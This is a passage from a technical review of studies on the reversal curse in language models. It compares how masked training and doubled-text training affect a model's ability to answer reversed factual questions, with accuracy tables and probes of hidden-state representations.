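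Models trained with next-token prediction managed some reversal with single-symbol names, with artificial families and with the identity bridge of Ma and colleagues. Kitouni and colleagues therefore still go too far when they describe the reversal curse as an inherent failure of that objective. However, these successes required special data or settings, while masking worked on isolated facts about invented people.

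### What happens when the model never has to predict the source

Coda-Forno and colleagues asked which part of masked training restores a model's ability to answer reversed questions. They compared Gemma, trained on the doubled texts, with BERT-Large, a masked model that attends in both directions. They also trained small models from scratch with each method on Lampinen and colleagues' simple reversal task. They then repeated the training without ever hiding the source.

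| Dataset | BERT-style masking | Doubled texts | Either method, source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reversals | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense entities | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

In the last column, the models still trained by filling in blanks, and the BERT-style models still attended in both directions. With the doubled texts, the model still had to write the source in the intact copy, but it could copy the source from the first half without using the target. Reverse answers therefore depend on practice at predicting the source from the target, not just on seeing the two together.

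That practice was not always enough. On the simple reversals, hiding the source was almost enough with doubled texts, but BERT-style masking worked reliably only when the researchers hid both the source and the target.

They also tried the opposite change on BERT-style models, hiding the source and the relation but never the target. These models scored 0% on the *forward* question. They had used the target as a clue but had not learned to produce it. Coda-Forno and colleagues connect this to chatbot training, where developers often compute the loss only on the reply. A model trained this way may learn to respond to facts in users' questions without learning to state them.

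A model could also pass the reverse test by learning only that two entities are associated. To check this, the researchers took facts such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and asked the models to complete "glon are more dangerous than". The models never answered "femp", so they had learned the direction of the relation.

### Whether a fact and its reverse share one entry

If masked training gave a model a single record of each fact, the forward and reverse questions should produce similar hidden states. Coda-Forno and colleagues recorded activations in the multilayer perceptron layers at the point where the model fills in the answer. They measured the cosine distance between states (one minus the cosine of the angle between them) and averaged it over 20 facts. With both methods, the state for a fact remained far from the state for its reverse, and in the BERT-style models the two were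 about as far apart as the states for unrelated facts.

Even if the states for a fact and its reverse are far apart, reversing a fact might always shift the state in the same direction, and a model could then reuse that shift for any fact. To test this, the researchers subtracted the state for each reverse from the state for its fact, and did the same for pairs of different facts. They then trained a logistic regression (a linear classifier) to tell the two kinds of difference apart.

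For the model trained on doubled texts, the classifier could not distinguish true reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. For the BERT-style model, it mainly confused true reversals with pairs of facts that had the same source. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that models trained with either method probably store a fact and its reverse as two separate entries, organised differently depending on the method.

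They note that this test can detect only linear structure, so it could miss a real connection. Suppose a model represents each fact by two numbers and reverses it by swapping them. The fact (3, 1) becomes (1, 3), and the difference is (2, −2). The fact (1, 4) becomes (4, 1), and the difference is (−3, 3). The coordinates of the difference always add up to zero, which is rarely true for unrelated facts. But if the differences in each group point in opposite directions equally often, a positive weight that helps with one example hurts with another. Logistic regression then does best with weights of zero and performs at chance, even though the model reverses every fact by the same rule. A classifier that also used the square of the coordinates' sum could find the pattern. Kim and colleagues' family models provide a real example, in which a bilinear score found relations between people that a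 fixed shift missed.

Kitouni and colleagues plotted the entities from their three-entity chains in two dimensions, and the results also point to more structure than the probes found. After training with a random masking rate, the plot seemed to show a regular shift that also held for entities the model had never seen in reverse. After left-to-right training, those entities formed separate groups with no apparent symmetry. This was a toy task, and the plot showed entities rather than whole facts, so it doesn't contradict the probes. A better test would be to change the stored forward fact and check whether the reverse answer changes too.

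### Adding a direction or removing dependence on context

Reversed copies and doubled texts clearly add the missing direction to the training data, so they don't test whether a model can infer it. Ordinary masking is less clear-cut, because no text puts B first, but the loss trains the model to predict A from B. The model has to infer less than a left-to-right model would, though it still has to apply what it learned from "____ is B" to a question of the form "B is ____".

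This distinction may not matter much to a developer. Masking teaches the model both directions of a fact from a sentence that states it in only one order, and it does this for every fact in the corpus, so nobody has to choose which facts to reverse. But if the model stores the two directions as separate entries, correcting a fact in one direction may leave the old answer in the other.

Other kinds of context still matter after masked training. Lin and colleagues' masked model did no better than chance on multiple-choice questions about description-first facts. Lv and colleagues' version of masked training for Llama raised accuracy on reversed name-first facts from 0% to about 70%. It hardly changed exact-match scores on reversed description-first facts, although the right descriptions became more probable. On mathematics problems that require working backwards from the answer, it raised accuracy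 only from 5.3% to 6.5%.

The clearest evidence comes from *DiffER* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which trained LLaDA on 1,513 statements of the form "A's parent is B", followed by questions of the form "A's parent is whom?" The model then answered four differently worded questions.

| Question | Direction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Who is A's parent? | Forward | 92.0% |
| Whose child is A? | Forward | 24.5% |
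| Who is B's child? | Reverse | 46.7% |
| Whose parent is B? | Reverse | 24.9% |

"Whose child is A?" has the same answer as the first question and follows the trained direction, yet the model did worse on it than on "Who is B's child?", which reverses that direction. Unfamiliar wording could therefore lower this model's accuracy more than a change of direction. The researchers then hid whole names at once and added training on reversed statements and inverse relations for 200 of the facts. Accuracy on "Whose child is A?" rose only to 28.1%.
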